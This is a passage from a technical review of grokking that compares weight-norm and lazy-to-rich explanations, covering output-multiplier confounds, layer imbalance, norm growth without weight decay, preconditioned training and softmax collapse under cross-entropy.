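This is an ordinary training step for v with learning rate η′ = α^(2/L) η and decay λ′ = λ/α^(2/L). The product η′λ′ equals ηλ, so decay shrinks both weight vectors by the same fraction per step.

With L = 2 and α = 16, the multiplier has the same effect as making the weights 4 times larger, the learning rate 16 times higher and the decay coefficient 16 times weaker. The two networks make identical predictions at every step, although one has four times the norm of the other. The derivation does not require squared-error loss, and the result still holds if each network's initial output is subtracted from its own predictions.

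Networks with different output scales should therefore be compared by an adjusted norm, α^(1/L)‖w‖, rather than the raw norm, because the adjusted norm is the same for both members of an equivalent pair. A supporter of the weight-norm account can restate it using this adjusted norm. At norm r, αf computes the same functions as f does at norm α^(1/L) r, so if f generalizes best around the norm w_c, αf does so around w_c/α^(1/L). Lowering α raises this critical norm, so with a small enough α the same starting weights are no longer too large.

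In the MNIST experiment, Liu and colleagues used a three-layer network, so L is 3. Ignoring bias terms, a multiplier of 0.0001 is then equivalent to making the weights about 21.5 times smaller. In one of their settings, the initial weights were 9 times the standard size. With that multiplier, they would act like weights at 0.42 times the standard size, and *Omnigrok* also predicts no grokking at that size.

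The restated account also predicts longer delays for larger multipliers. Suppose decay acts alone after the fit, as in Liu and colleagues' formula, and the learning rate is η₀/α² with λ unchanged. The delay in steps is then

t ≈ [ln(‖w₀‖/w_c) + (ln α)/L] × α²/(η₀λ)

Here w_c is the critical norm without a multiplier. A larger α puts the starting weights further above the critical norm and slows their decay. At α = 16 the weights shrink 256 times more slowly per step than at α = 1, while the output begins to fit the data at the same speed. A small enough α makes the bracket negative, which means the network starts below its critical norm and should not grok.

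So for homogeneous networks, the sweeps refute an account based on the raw norm but do not favour laziness over the adjusted norm, because changing one at the start of training changes the other. The teacher-student task could in principle separate the two, because the student network's tanh units are not homogeneous and no uniform enlargement of their weights has exactly the same effect as a multiplier. However, grokking in that task depends on the accuracy cut-off.

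Kumar and colleagues have better evidence from networks trained by plain gradient descent without weight decay, where the learning-rate rule had no decay to weaken. In those runs the multiplier also changed the delay, and the norm grew during training.

### Transformers trained with AdamW

The transformer experiment fits the lazy-to-rich account less well than the main result suggests. In an appendix, Kumar and colleagues compared the network with its linear approximation around the initial weights and found that the two soon diverged, although the network still grokked. They attribute the early divergence to weight decay and suspect that Adam's early behaviour contributes, since the weight norm rises sharply at the start of this run. In the teacher-student task, which they also trained with AdamW, the linear approximation stayed close to the network until the loss had halved. They conclude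 that a lazy-to-rich transition is sufficient for delayed feature learning but not necessary.

How much this damages the lazy-to-rich account depends on when the features begin to change. The account requires them to change before the network generalizes, so the NTK can move during the delay without contradicting it. But if the features changed substantially while the network was still fitting its training data, the fit would not be lazy, which would count against the account. An early departure from the linear approximation suggests that this happened.

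Other measurements mostly concern the period before generalization. *Two Speeds of Learning* cites work by Zheng and colleagues in which the kernel distance, defined as one minus the cosine similarity between the NTK matrices at two times, changed appreciably before grokking began. In the paper's own experiments, the network's internal features and its readout were also improving by then. These results rule out a kernel that stays fixed until generalization, but they are compatible with a slow change that starts soon after the network fits the training data. Pracher and colleagues distinguish a kernel that has left the lazy regime from one that has acquired something relevant to the task. They cite a study of modular arithmetic by Lin in which the leading directions of the NTK line up with the periodic features of the solution, and this alignment changes through grokking.

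A more serious problem is that a sweep of the multiplier α can vary the learning rate and the regularization as well as laziness. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, examined this problem in a one-layer transformer with the settings of Nanda and colleagues. Dividing the learning rate by α² makes sense for gradient descent on squared error. But Adam's steps hardly depend on the size of the gradient, so a rate of η₀/α² gives networks with a large α much smaller steps. Common implementations of AdamW also multiply the decay by the learning rate, so the same rule weakens the decay per step by a factor of α².

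With the learning rate set to η₀/α², Singh and colleagues found that a larger α delayed generalization, as Kumar and colleagues had, but the sizes of the weight updates differed greatly between runs. With the learning rate fixed at 0.001 for every α, the updates were comparable early in training, and networks with a larger α generalized sooner. Singh and colleagues also confirmed that raising either the learning rate or the weight decay alone speeds up generalization in this transformer.

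The confounding could be large. At α = 0.15, the multiplier at which Kumar and colleagues saw grokking disappear, the rule raises both the learning rate and the decay per step by a factor of 44. In Nanda and colleagues' run, generalization came about 8,000 steps after memorization. If this delay is inversely proportional to the decay per step, the rule would cut it to roughly 180 steps without any change in laziness. This estimate assumes that Kumar and colleagues applied the rule to the transformer as their appendix states it, which is also how Singh and colleagues understand them. The same confounding could explain the trade-off they found between multiplier and decay, in which a larger α restored grokking that strong decay had removed.

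But a fixed learning rate does not isolate the effect of laziness either. Adam then moves the weights about equally far per step whatever α is, but the same movement changes the output α times as much, so a network with a large α can fit its data in fewer steps. Dividing the rate by α would make the output initially change at the same speed for every α, and multiplying λ by α would then keep the decay per step constant. The reversed trend therefore shows that the original result depends on the learning-rate rule, but not that making a transformer lazier speeds up generalization.

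Singh and colleagues attribute the reversal to the softmax, which turns output scores into probabilities. Multiplying the scores by α before the softmax makes the probabilities more extreme, as lowering a temperature would. *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* isolates this effect in a two-layer network on modular addition, also trained with AdamW at a fixed learning rate, but with the weights rescaled to keep their norm constant. Holding the norm 15% higher made generalization take 3.4 times as long. Dividing the scores by a constant, to return them to their size before the norm was raised, removed 83% of the added time for one modulus and 89% for another.

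This supports an adjusted norm under cross-entropy, since most of the effect of larger weights came from larger scores. It gives less support to laziness, because the paper attributes the delay to saturation. Once the scores on the training examples are large, the probabilities are close to 0 or 1 and the gradient is tiny, and a network can reach that state whether or not its features have changed. Scaling the scores down also barely changed the time to memorize (175 to 200 steps for one modulus) and shortened only the delay that followed. With squared error, the target fixes the size of the output, so the same intervention could change little. Raising the norm still made generalization take 1.7 to 1.9 times as long, through some other mechanism.

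With the norm held constant, smaller scores led to earlier generalization, the opposite of what Singh and colleagues found at a fixed learning rate. This was also true of a transformer without layer normalization, where the time to generalize fell from 16,100 steps to 3,500. Singh and colleagues let the norm change freely, so a network with a small multiplier could compensate by keeping larger weights, which may explain the disagreement. In any case, the effect of an output multiplier on a transformer depends on how one treats the learning rate, the weight decay and the norm, so a single sweep of α is weak evidence about laziness.

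Singh and colleagues also looked for laziness in the internal features from which the transformer computes its answer. They measured the effective rank of the matrix of these features' correlations over the training examples, which is roughly the number of independent directions that the features occupy. The rank changed continuously throughout training, and they conclude that the network learns richly from the start. They also found that the delay before generalization depended on where in the network they applied layer normalization, which rescales a layer's inputs to a standard size. The variants that generalized sooner tended to reach a low rank sooner. Effective rank is only an indirect measure of laziness, because it does not compare the network with its linear approximation. But together with Kumar and colleagues' appendix, this result makes a lazy first phase doubtful in the best-known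 example of grokking. Singh and colleagues limit their conclusions to transformers that learn modular addition with adaptive optimizers.

### Changing the balance between layers

An output multiplier doesn't change the raw weight norm, but it does change the adjusted norm. Moving weight from one layer to another can change how lazily the network learns without changing either norm.

Kunin and colleagues analyze this in a linear network with one hidden unit, f = a(w · x), where the vector w holds the incoming weights and the number a is the outgoing weight. Let the layers have learning rates η_w and η_a, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the product aw. In the limit of small steps, training without decay follows

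da/dt = −η_a (w · g) and dw/dt = −η_w a g

The quantities η_w a² and η_a‖w‖² then change at exactly the same rate, −2η_aη_w a(w · g). Their difference,

δ = η_w a² − η_a‖w‖²

therefore keeps its initial value throughout training. With equal learning rates, δ compares the squared sizes of the two layers.

If δ is zero, both layers learn at similar speeds and training is rich. If δ is large and positive, which Kunin and colleagues call an upstream initialization, the outgoing weight a is large and stays nearly constant while the small incoming weights w change. In the linear network this training is lazy, because a dominates the NTK. If δ is large and negative (a downstream initialization), a changes first, which alters the size of the network's response but hardly its direction. Then w slowly turns towards the right direction, in a time proportional to |δ|, and the NTK changes with it.

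In the downstream case, a lazy phase is followed by a delayed rich phase, and the imbalance between the layers causes the delay without any weight decay. This is not quite grokking, because in the exactly solved case only one direction fits the training data, so the training loss also stays above its minimum until w has turned to that direction.

Upstream networks behave differently when they use rectified linear units. When a unit's incoming weights are small, a slight change can turn them in a new direction, and their direction determines which inputs activate the unit. An upstream network that starts with small outputs therefore learns features very quickly, even though its weights move only a short distance in total. A downstream network keeps nearly the same activation pattern and fits the data by changing how strongly its units respond. This learning is lazy as long as the network has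 enough units.

Kunin and colleagues compared these cases in a student network with 50 hidden units that learned from a teacher with three. Each unit starts with incoming weights of length τ/r and an outgoing weight of size τr. Replacing r with 1/r swaps these two values, which reverses the sign of δ but leaves the total norm and the product of the two values unchanged. With τ = 0.1 and δ = ±1, one network has incoming weights of length 0.01 and outgoing weights of size 1, and the other has the reverse. Only the upstream student's units lined up with the teacher's. In a larger version with 100 inputs and 1,000 training examples, upstream students with small τ also had the lowest test loss.

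This pair separates norm from laziness more cleanly than the multiplier does, because neither the raw norm nor the adjusted norm can explain why the two students learned so differently. However, the norm is equal only within such mirrored pairs. A balanced unit with the same τ has a norm of about 0.14, while the unbalanced ones have a norm of 1.0. The comparison also covers only feature learning and test loss, not the length of a delay.

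Weight decay would confound the comparison. If both layers have the same learning rate η and decay λ, the decay makes δ shrink roughly in proportion to e^(−2ηλt), where t is the number of steps. This gradually balances the layers, and balanced layers have the smallest total norm for a given product of their lengths. In a downstream network, decay could therefore end the lazy phase and lower the norm at the same time.

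Kunin and colleagues studied grokking in a one-layer transformer trained on modular arithmetic. They divided its embedding weights, which turn the input symbols and their positions into vectors, by factors from 0.1 to 10, and recorded when held-out accuracy reached 99%. They combined each factor with output multipliers from 0.5 to 1.5, dividing the learning rate by the square of the multiplier as Kumar and colleagues had. Smaller embeddings considerably shortened the time to generalization, although the embeddings make up less than 6% of the network's parameters. The network generalized fastest with small embeddings and a multiplier that favours rich training.

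In this experiment they shrank the embeddings without enlarging another layer to compensate, so the total norm fell. How much it fell depends on both the number of embedding weights and their initial size. The result agrees with their theory, but a supporter of the weight-norm account could attribute it to the smaller norm.

*What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* holds the total weight norm of a two-layer network fixed while shifting weight from the embedding to the output layer. The shift changed the time to generalization by up to a factor of 2.2 for one modulus and 1.7 for another. The total norm cannot explain this difference because it stayed fixed. However, the experiment is not a pure test of laziness, because the shift also altered what the embedding could represent and probably the size of the scores.

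## Grokking without weight decay while the weight norm grows

The multiplier sweeps leave the adjusted norm as a possible explanation. A network that generalizes while its norm grows is a harder case for the weight-norm account. The multiplier is fixed during a run, so the adjusted norm grows in proportion to the raw one, and neither can be falling towards a critical value. Kumar and colleagues trained two such networks by plain gradient descent on squared error, with no weight decay.

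### Modular addition with plain gradient descent

Kumar and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 units to add two numbers modulo 23. The network receives each number as a one-hot vector of length 23. They trained it on 90% of the 529 possible pairs, with a learning rate of 100, and tested it on the other 53. They saw the same curves with most other moduli and a wide range of hidden widths.

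The weight norm rose during training, and the network generalized late. In a run of this kind, training accuracy reached 100% after about 2,000 steps, and the network generalized after 3,000 to 4,000. This delay is modest compared with the nearly thousandfold delay that Power and colleagues found. The test is also easier than it looks, because about 46 of the 53 test pairs appear in the training set in reverse order (9 + 4 for 4 + 9). A network that had memorized its training pairs and learned that order does not matter would answer most of the test pairs correctly.

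The loss curves show that when the network had every training answer right, its training loss was still about 0.06 and falling towards zero. The network kept changing because squared error also requires outputs of the right size. Without weight decay, only this error can move the weights, so plain gradient descent stops once the training loss is exactly zero.

The same error also drives the norm. Take a homogeneous network of degree L, and let f be an output and y its target. If the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, gradient descent with very small steps changes the squared norm at the rate

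d‖w‖²/dt = 2L Σ f(y − f)

where the sum runs over all outputs on all training examples. A term is positive if the output lies between zero and its target, and negative if the output overshoots. A network whose outputs start well below their targets will therefore usually gain norm as it fits the data, whether or not it groks. As the errors vanish, the norm stops changing.

### A polynomial task that can be solved by hand

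In the other counterexample, the network has to learn a quadratic function of D inputs,

y(x) = ½(β · x)²

where β is a fixed vector. The inputs are independent normal variables with variance 1/D, so x has a length of about 1. The network has N hidden units with weight vectors wᵢ:

f(x) = (α/N) Σ φ(wᵢ · x), with φ(h) = h + (ε/2)h²

Here α is the output multiplier, and ε sets how strongly the units respond to squares. Only the vectors wᵢ change during training.

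Because φ is quadratic, the output depends on the weights only through two averages over the hidden units, the mean weight vector w̄ = (1/N) Σ wᵢ and the matrix M = (1/N) Σ wᵢwᵢᵀ:

f(x) = α w̄ · x + (αε/2) xᵀMx

M measures how much weight the network has in each direction of the input space. Its trace, Tr M, is the average squared length of the weight vectors, so the network's squared weight norm is N Tr M. At the start of training in a wide network, w̄ is close to zero and M is close to the identity matrix, so the weight is spread almost equally over all directions and Tr M is close to D. The network computes the target exactly if w̄ = 0 and αεM = ββᵀ. Its weight vectors then all lie along β and average to zero.

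The initial features suit this task badly. Up to a constant factor, the NTK at the start is

K(x, x′) = x · x′ + ε²(x · x′)²

The first term lets a lazy network learn linear functions, and the second lets it learn quadratic ones. The larger the kernel's eigenvalue for a function, the faster the network learns it. Kumar and colleagues derive an eigenvalue of 1/D for linear functions and 2ε²/D² for quadratic ones (their main text prints 2ε/D²). The only exception is |x|², which has a larger eigenvalue but carries no information about the direction of β. Jiang, Voronin and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with D = 100 and ε = 0.25 in *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent*. These values give eigenvalues of 0.01 and 0.0000125, so a lazy network learns linear functions 800 times faster.

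The target has no linear part, but a finite set of training labels always appears to have one. Jiang and colleagues' version has 450 training examples, and a linear function of 100 input variables can account by chance for roughly a fifth of the variation in their labels. The lazy network fits this accidental pattern first, but the pattern doesn't help it predict the labels of new examples.

The expected squared error on new inputs splits into three parts:

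test loss = ¼[(|β|² − αε Tr M)/D]² + ‖αεM − ββᵀ‖²/(2D²) + α²|w̄|²/D

The first part is the error in the total size of the quadratic response, the second is mostly the error in its direction, and the third comes from the linear response. When Kumar and colleagues tracked these parts through a run, the linear part grew first and pushed the test loss up. After 1,000 to 2,000 steps, M began to line up with β, the linear part shrank, and the test loss fell. The outcome also depended on the amount of data, as the lazy-to-rich account predicts. With 50 examples the network ended up worse than random guessing, with 120 it grokked, and with 500 the training and test losses fell together.

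They also changed how well the initial features suited the task without changing the multiplier. In one experiment, they replaced the labels with an eigenvector of the initial NTK matrix. With the eigenvector that the kernel learns fastest, the network generalized at once. With the 70th it grokked, and with the 100th it never generalized. In another experiment, they mixed a small part of the final solution into the initial weights, and the early rise in test loss disappeared. The eigenvector experiment is good evidence for the lazy-to-rich account, because changing the labels could remove the delay or prevent generalization entirely, even with the same kind of initial weights. A supporter of the weight-norm account could answer that the critical norm depends on the labels, but would then need a way to calculate that norm for each set of labels without using results from the run.

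### How much the growing norm proves

Kumar and colleagues report that the weight norm also rose in the polynomial task and conclude that no theory based on a falling norm can explain grokking in general. But in this task, the norm rose or fell depending on whether they subtracted the network's initial output.

Without the subtraction, the ideal solution has Tr M = |β|²/(αε), compared with D at the start. The norm has to rise if |β|² is larger than αεD and fall if it is smaller. With the subtraction, the network has to produce the target through the change in M alone, so the ideal solution that leaves the other directions as they were has

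Tr M = D + |β|²/(αε)

and the norm has to rise whatever α is. The table uses D = 100 and ε = 0.25 again, with |β|² = 100 so that β · x has a variance of 1.

| Multiplier α | Final Tr M without subtraction | Change in norm | Final Tr M with subtraction | Change in norm | Final squared weight along β with subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | × 2 | 500 | × 2.24 | 401 |
| 4 | 100 | none | 200 | × 1.41 | 101 |
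| 16 | 25 | × 0.5 | 125 | × 1.12 | 26 |

According to an appendix, they trained the network with the subtraction in their experiments generally, and no caption makes an exception. The plot of the rising norm in the polynomial task therefore most likely shows a network whose norm had to rise. Their formula for the test loss and their ideal solution omit the subtraction, so it is unclear whether they used it for the plot that splits the loss into parts. The appendix's statement would also cover the modular addition run, although the description of that run mentions neither a multiplier nor a subtraction.

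If the polynomial network did have its initial output subtracted, the sign of the target alone determined which way its norm moved. For the target −½(β · x)², the ideal trace would be D − |β|²/(αε), a solution that exists only if αε is at least |β|², and the norm would have to fall. Such a network might not grok, since it would lose weight along β instead of gaining it. The subtraction also makes the network output zero at its initial weights instead of at zero weights, so a large norm no longer means that the network uses a lot of weight to produce its output. This weakens Kumar and colleagues' use of the run as evidence against Varma and colleagues' theory of circuit efficiency.

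Leaving out the subtraction would not give a cleaner test. With α = 16, the initial output would average 2 when the target averages 0.5, so the network would have to change M drastically to bring its output down, which is not lazy training. A better design would cancel the initial output with paired hidden units of opposite sign, as Kunin and colleagues do. With α = 16, the average squared weight along β would then have to grow from 1 to at least 25, for a target of either sign. Without weight decay, little would shrink the weights in the other 99 directions, so the norm would grow by about 11%. The counterexample would probably still hold in this design, although the published version makes norm growth inevitable.

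The last row of the table also shows that feature learning has little effect on the norm. The squared weight along β grows 26-fold, which lets the network generalize, while the norm grows by only 12%. The norm changes so little because it adds up the weight in all 100 directions, and only the direction β matters for the task.

The weight norm grows in these runs, so grokking does not always require a falling norm. *Omnigrok* also cannot explain the runs by supposing that the networks started below the good range of norms, because a network well below that range cannot fit its training data, and these networks fitted most of theirs before they generalized. But both counterexamples depend on training error that remains during the delay, so they do not show what would end the delay in a network that has fitted its data exactly.

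### Transformers, images and film reviews

Later studies report rising norms in larger networks. *When Data Falls Short* reports this for transformers that learned modular addition and subtraction with Adam and no weight decay, but with a teacher network. The teacher, also a transformer, first grokked the task modulo 113 using 35% of the pairs. A student then learned the same operation modulo 107, partly by matching the teacher's output probabilities. With 30% of the pairs and no teacher, the student did not generalize within 15,000 iterations unless it had weight decay. With a teacher, it generalized without weight decay, even with 20% of the pairs, and its norm kept rising.

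This result shows that a transformer can reach a generalizing solution while its weight norm grows. It is weaker evidence about grokking, because the teacher supplied information that the training labels lack and made generalization come much sooner. A better test would be a network that leaves a memorizing solution without a teacher, which many networks trained on cross-entropy fail to do without weight decay.

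Golechha also observed grokking without weight decay while the norm increased, according to Prakash and Martin's *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026). Golechha used a network for MNIST images and an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text one word at a time, for IMDb film reviews. Prakash and Martin later compared the norm with three other measures of progress that Golechha had proposed, including the sparsity of the network's activations and the entropy of its weights.

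Prakash and Martin then trained a three-layer MNIST network, with the same width of 200 as in *Omnigrok*, for ten million steps without weight decay. Training accuracy levelled off between 10,000 and 100,000 steps. Test accuracy began to climb after about 100,000 steps and peaked at around a million, while the weight norm increased. By the end, test accuracy had fallen to about 50%, although the network still classified every training image correctly. This collapse could not be detected from the norm. The network had fitted its training images before its test accuracy rose, which networks with norms well below the good range in *Omnigrok* cannot do. This is evidence against explaining the rise and fall in test accuracy by the norm passing up through that range. Adding weight decay made the collapse smaller, so decay helped to preserve generalization even though the network could generalize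 without it.

Jiang and colleagues compared three training methods on MNIST, starting each network from weights eight times the standard size. The networks had a width of 250 and trained on 1,000 images with squared error. The methods were AdamW with a weight decay of 0.1, Adam without decay, and a method that uses the curvature of the loss. Test accuracy rose late with all three, but the weight norm could rise, fall or stay level, depending on the method. Five more random seeds gave almost the same curves. Since all the networks began at the same initialization scale, it is hard to see how whether the norm rose or fell could explain the delay they shared. However, the curvature-based method ended with a lower test accuracy than the others.

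A separate objection applies to all the MNIST evidence. *Two Speeds of Learning* repeatedly fitted a new linear classifier to the network's last hidden layer in the *Omnigrok* version of the task. The classifier's accuracy fell before the network generalized, so the internal features were getting worse. Both this decline and the delay in generalization disappeared with ordinary initial weights and more training images. The paper concludes that the delay comes from a badly adjusted output layer on top of deteriorating features. If that is right, the MNIST runs still show that test accuracy can rise late without a falling norm, but they offer little evidence that the network was slowly learning better features all along.

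### Preconditioned gradient descent

The curvature-based method was part of a test of the lazy-to-rich account. If a network generalizes late because it spends a long time in the lazy regime, getting through that regime faster should shorten the delay.

Gradient descent is slow there because the NTK learns some patterns much faster than others. In the lazy regime, the part of the training error that lies along an eigenvector of the NTK matrix shrinks at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue k. Preconditioned gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a matrix that evens out these rates. Jiang and colleagues mostly used the Levenberg–Marquardt method. Let J be the matrix of the output's gradients at the training inputs, so that the NTK matrix is JJᵀ. The step is then

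w → w − η(μI + JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀ(f − y)

and the error along each eigenvector shrinks at a rate proportional to k/(μ + k), where μ is a damping constant. If two eigenvalues differ by a factor of 800, as in the polynomial task, and μ equals the smaller one, the rates differ by a factor of only 2. Without damping, the method becomes Gauss–Newton, which reduces the error along all eigenvectors at the same rate, apart from those whose eigenvalues are too small to handle numerically.

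Preconditioning shortened the delay in every task tested. On addition modulo 23, a larger output multiplier lengthened the delay under gradient descent but made little difference under Levenberg–Marquardt. On the polynomial task, the gap between the falls in training and test loss no longer depended on the multiplier. On MNIST, test accuracy stayed low despite the shorter delay until training switched to AdamW. After 2,000 Levenberg–Marquardt steps and 20,000 AdamW steps, the network reached the accuracy of one trained with AdamW throughout.

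A transformer trained on addition modulo 97 did worse. Neither Gauss–Newton nor Adam used weight decay. With Gauss–Newton, test accuracy began to rise earlier but stalled at about 45%, whereas with Adam it reached nearly 100%. Switching from Gauss–Newton to Adam after 3,000 steps did lead to full generalization, but it took about as many further steps as Adam needed from the start.

Jiang and colleagues regard the shorter delays as strong evidence for a transition from lazy to rich training. The results fit that account, but they also fit faster learning within a fixed kernel. Preconditioning speeds up such learning, so if part of the late improvement comes from patterns that the initial features can express but the network learns slowly, that part would arrive sooner without any new features. Jiang and colleagues attribute the low final accuracy to preconditioned networks staying close to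 the lazy regime. The networks may stay there because, without weight decay, training error drives the features to change, and preconditioning removes that error quickly.

The polynomial task is better evidence for feature learning. A general quadratic function of 100 inputs has 5,050 coefficients, and the initial kernel cannot determine them from 450 examples, so a large fall in test loss requires new features. But the experiment also set the damping in proportion to 1/α, so runs with different multipliers also had different damping.

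With cross-entropy on MNIST, the choice of method no longer made a difference. Jiang and colleagues followed the recipe in *Omnigrok* and used a weight decay of 0.01 with every method. Test accuracy levelled off at about 55% and later jumped to about 75%. By then the training loss had reached zero to machine precision, so only weight decay could still change the weights, and Jiang and colleagues accept that the falling norm produced the generalization.

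Yet if the network has no bias terms, a falling norm cannot be the whole mechanism, because shrinking all the weights in proportion does not change how the network classifies any input. More likely, the weights shrank until the training loss was no longer negligible, and its gradient then began to change the network in other ways. In that case, the norm had to fall before those changes could happen, but its fall did not itself improve accuracy.

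### What else could be shrinking

With weight decay, networks can generalize at fairly similar weight norms. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) tracked six configurations with different architectures, activation functions and regularization. In each, the norm fell quickly towards a low plateau, and the network grokked near the end of the fall. The root-mean-square size of the weights started between 0.1 and 0.4 in the five models with a width of 512, and was about 0.022 when they grokked, with a standard deviation of 0.003 between models. The activation function affected how fast the norm fell but not the norm at which the network generalized. The paper presents this as evidence for a threshold norm. But the norm changes little near a plateau, so networks with similar plateaus would generalize at similar norms even if something else caused them to generalize.

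Supporters of the weight-norm account can appeal to implicit regularization to explain grokking without weight decay, as Liu and colleagues did for their molecule experiment. One candidate is the slingshot mechanism, an instability of adaptive training methods such as Adam. Nanda and colleagues cite an argument that slingshots can cause grokking without explicit regularization and may act as an implicit regularizer. That argument could apply to the transformers trained with Adam, but not to the networks of Kumar and colleagues, which were trained with plain gradient descent.

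Implicit regularization also has to reduce some quantity, and in those networks it was not the weight norm. The distance from the initial weights, which gradient descent often keeps small, grows too. In the linear approximation, the lazy solution is already the fit closest to the initial weights, so the network has to move further away to generalize.

In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) replace weight decay with a general penalty h(w) of strength λ. Their theorem assumes that gradient descent can find a good fit near the initial weights. If λ is small, the network first reaches such a fit, and the penalty then slowly moves it towards the fit with the smallest h. This second phase takes a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηλ). If the fit with the smallest h generalizes, the network groks, and the delay follows the same rule as with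 weight decay.

They tested two penalties besides weight decay. The sum of the absolute values of the weights favours solutions with many zeros, and the nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values, favours matrices of low rank. On addition modulo 97, with 40% of the pairs used for training, each penalty made a network grok, and the delay grew as ηλ shrank. With the absolute-value penalty, the network generalized even though the Euclidean norm of its weights rose. The sum of absolute values can fall while the Euclidean norm rises. For example, if the weights change from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (3, 0, 0, 0), the sum falls from 4 to 3 and the norm rises from 2 to 3. In a teacher-student task, the delay also grew as ηλ shrank with a penalty on errors in the network's derivatives, which does not measure the size of the weights.

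Notsawo and colleagues also found a task in which lowering the Euclidean norm does not lead to the right answer. The model has to recover a vector of 100 numbers, only 5 of them nonzero, from 30 linear measurements. With a weak absolute-value penalty, it fitted the measurements early and found the right vector much later. With weight decay alone and a large initial vector, the error in the recovered vector also dropped abruptly after a long delay, as the norm shrank, but the final vector was wrong because the vector with the smallest Euclidean norm that fits the measurements is not the sparse one.

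Gradient descent favoured sparse solutions without any penalty when the unknown vector was written as the entry-by-entry product of two or more trainable vectors that started from small values. Gradient descent can therefore implicitly regularize towards something other than a small Euclidean norm, which could in principle explain the rising norms in Kumar and colleagues' runs. In the polynomial task, the ideal change in M has rank one, so some measure of rank might fall while the norm rises. Testing this would require choosing the measure in advance and tracking it through the delay, because almost any solution looks simple by some measure.

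A weight-norm account that allows any such measure is much broader than the one in *Omnigrok*, but it covers a case that the lazy-to-rich account cannot. A model whose weights are the 100 numbers themselves is linear in those weights, so its features never change, yet it reaches the right vector long after it has fitted the measurements.

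## Cross-entropy loss without weight decay: why many networks fail to grok

Kumar and colleagues saw networks grok while their weight norm grew, but they trained those networks on squared error. With cross-entropy loss, many networks that grok with weight decay never generalize without it and only memorize their training data. This seems to favour the weight-norm account, which holds that a norm that starts too large stays too large if nothing shrinks the weights.

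### Experiments that remove the decay

Nanda and colleagues trained their modular addition transformer without weight decay, and it did not grok. To check whether it was slowly learning the rotation method with no visible effect on accuracy, they removed the periodic components that the method uses from the network's output and measured the loss on the training pairs. This loss rises as a network comes to rely on the method. Without decay it did not rise, which suggests that the generalizing circuit never began to form.

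They then replaced weight decay with dropout, which switches off a random share of the hidden units at each step. All three runs grokked when that share was 20% or 50%. Dropout does not pull the weights towards zero, so this transformer could evidently generalize without that pull. A penalty on the absolute values of the weights never made it grok, although Notsawo and colleagues found that this kind of penalty works in other networks.

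In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) measured how often grokking happens across multiple runs. Ootani trained a transformer with about 12,000 parameters to add two digits modulo 10, using 80 of the 100 possible pairs.

| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Mean of the best held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 42% |
| 0.01 | 27% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 82% |
| 1 | 0% | 2% |

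Ootani reads the rise and fall as the pattern that *Omnigrok* predicts, in which too little decay leaves the norm too large and too much prevents the network from learning. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) supports the claim about too much decay. Its small network, trained on cross-entropy, grokked in all five runs at each decay from 0.01 to 0.1, but at 0.3 and above the weights shrank almost to zero and accuracy stayed at chance. At a decay of 0.3, the weights lost 0.3% of their size per step, the same rate as in Ootani's runs at a decay of 1.

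The first half is less secure. Ootani counts a run as grokked if its held-out accuracy ever reaches 70%, and training accuracy was ahead of held-out accuracy only briefly, so these runs are better evidence about whether a network generalizes than about a long delay. The difference between 20% and 27% is too small to mean much. (The 27% cannot come from the ten runs per setting that Ootani reports, but it matches a larger experiment at the same decay, where 81 of 300 runs grokked.) Some networks also generalized with no decay. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a model that behaves similarly, in which late generalization can happen without regularization, though regularization changes the delay or determines whether test performance reaches a given target.

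Ootani also found that rounding error can determine whether a network groks. Using four processor threads instead of one changes only the order in which the computer adds numbers, but it changed whether the network grokked in 49 of 300 runs. The total number of runs that grokked changed little, from 74 to 81. Comparing one run with decay to one without therefore gives only weak evidence about the effect of decay. Rounding error had no consistent effect in Ootani's runs, but in cross-entropy training without decay it can systematically prevent generalization.

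### How learning stops after the fit

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, explain the failure in two steps. First the network lowers its loss mainly by enlarging its scores, and then the scores become so large that the computer rounds the gradient to zero.

Write z for the scores, and define the score gap of a training example as

m = z_right − log Σ e^(z_wrong)

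where the sum runs over the wrong answers. The cross-entropy loss on the example is log(1 + e^(−m)). Once the network has every training answer right, multiplying all its scores by the same number above 1 widens every gap and lowers the loss, but changes no answer. With two possible answers and a gap of 2, the loss is 0.127. Tripling the scores makes the gap 6 and the loss 0.0025, about 50 times lower, and the network generalizes no better than before.

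A homogeneous network can enlarge its scores by scaling up its weight vector without changing the vector's direction. Prieto and colleagues call this naïve loss minimization. They measured the angle between the weight updates and the direction that only enlarges the scores, and found that the two aligned soon after the network fit the training data. In the output layers, the cosine of the angle reached 0.9, so most of each update there made the network more confident in answers it already gave.

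The second step comes from the way computers store numbers. In the common 32-bit format, adding a number below about 6 × 10⁻⁸ to 1 gives exactly 1. The standard calculation of cross-entropy adds e^(−m) to 1, so once the gap m exceeds about 16.6, the computed loss and the gradient for the right answer's score are exactly zero. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) gives the example of a network that scores the right answer 9 and two wrong answers −9 each. The gap is 17.3 and the true loss is about 3 × 10⁻⁸, but standard software returns zero. The limit on the gap is about 5.5 in a common 16-bit format and 36.7 in the 64-bit format.

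Prieto and colleagues call this failure softmax collapse. They trained networks on addition modulo 113 without weight decay and recorded the share of training examples past the limit. With enough training data, test accuracy began to improve, then stopped when collapse set in, which happened later in 64-bit than in 32-bit arithmetic. When they trained on 40% of the pairs, collapse came before test accuracy had improved. To test whether the missing gradient was the cause, they removed the gradient for the right answers from step 6,000 onwards in a network that was generalizing, and learning stopped in much the same way.

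The same failure changes how to interpret the cross-entropy MNIST runs in which earlier studies enlarged the initial weights 100 times. Prieto and colleagues repeated that experiment and found that almost every training image was soon past the limit. Without weight decay, test accuracy never made its second jump, but with it the norm fell, the gradients returned and test accuracy rose. The norm had to fall in these runs because of the number format, so a network with equally large weights and accurate gradients might have kept learning.

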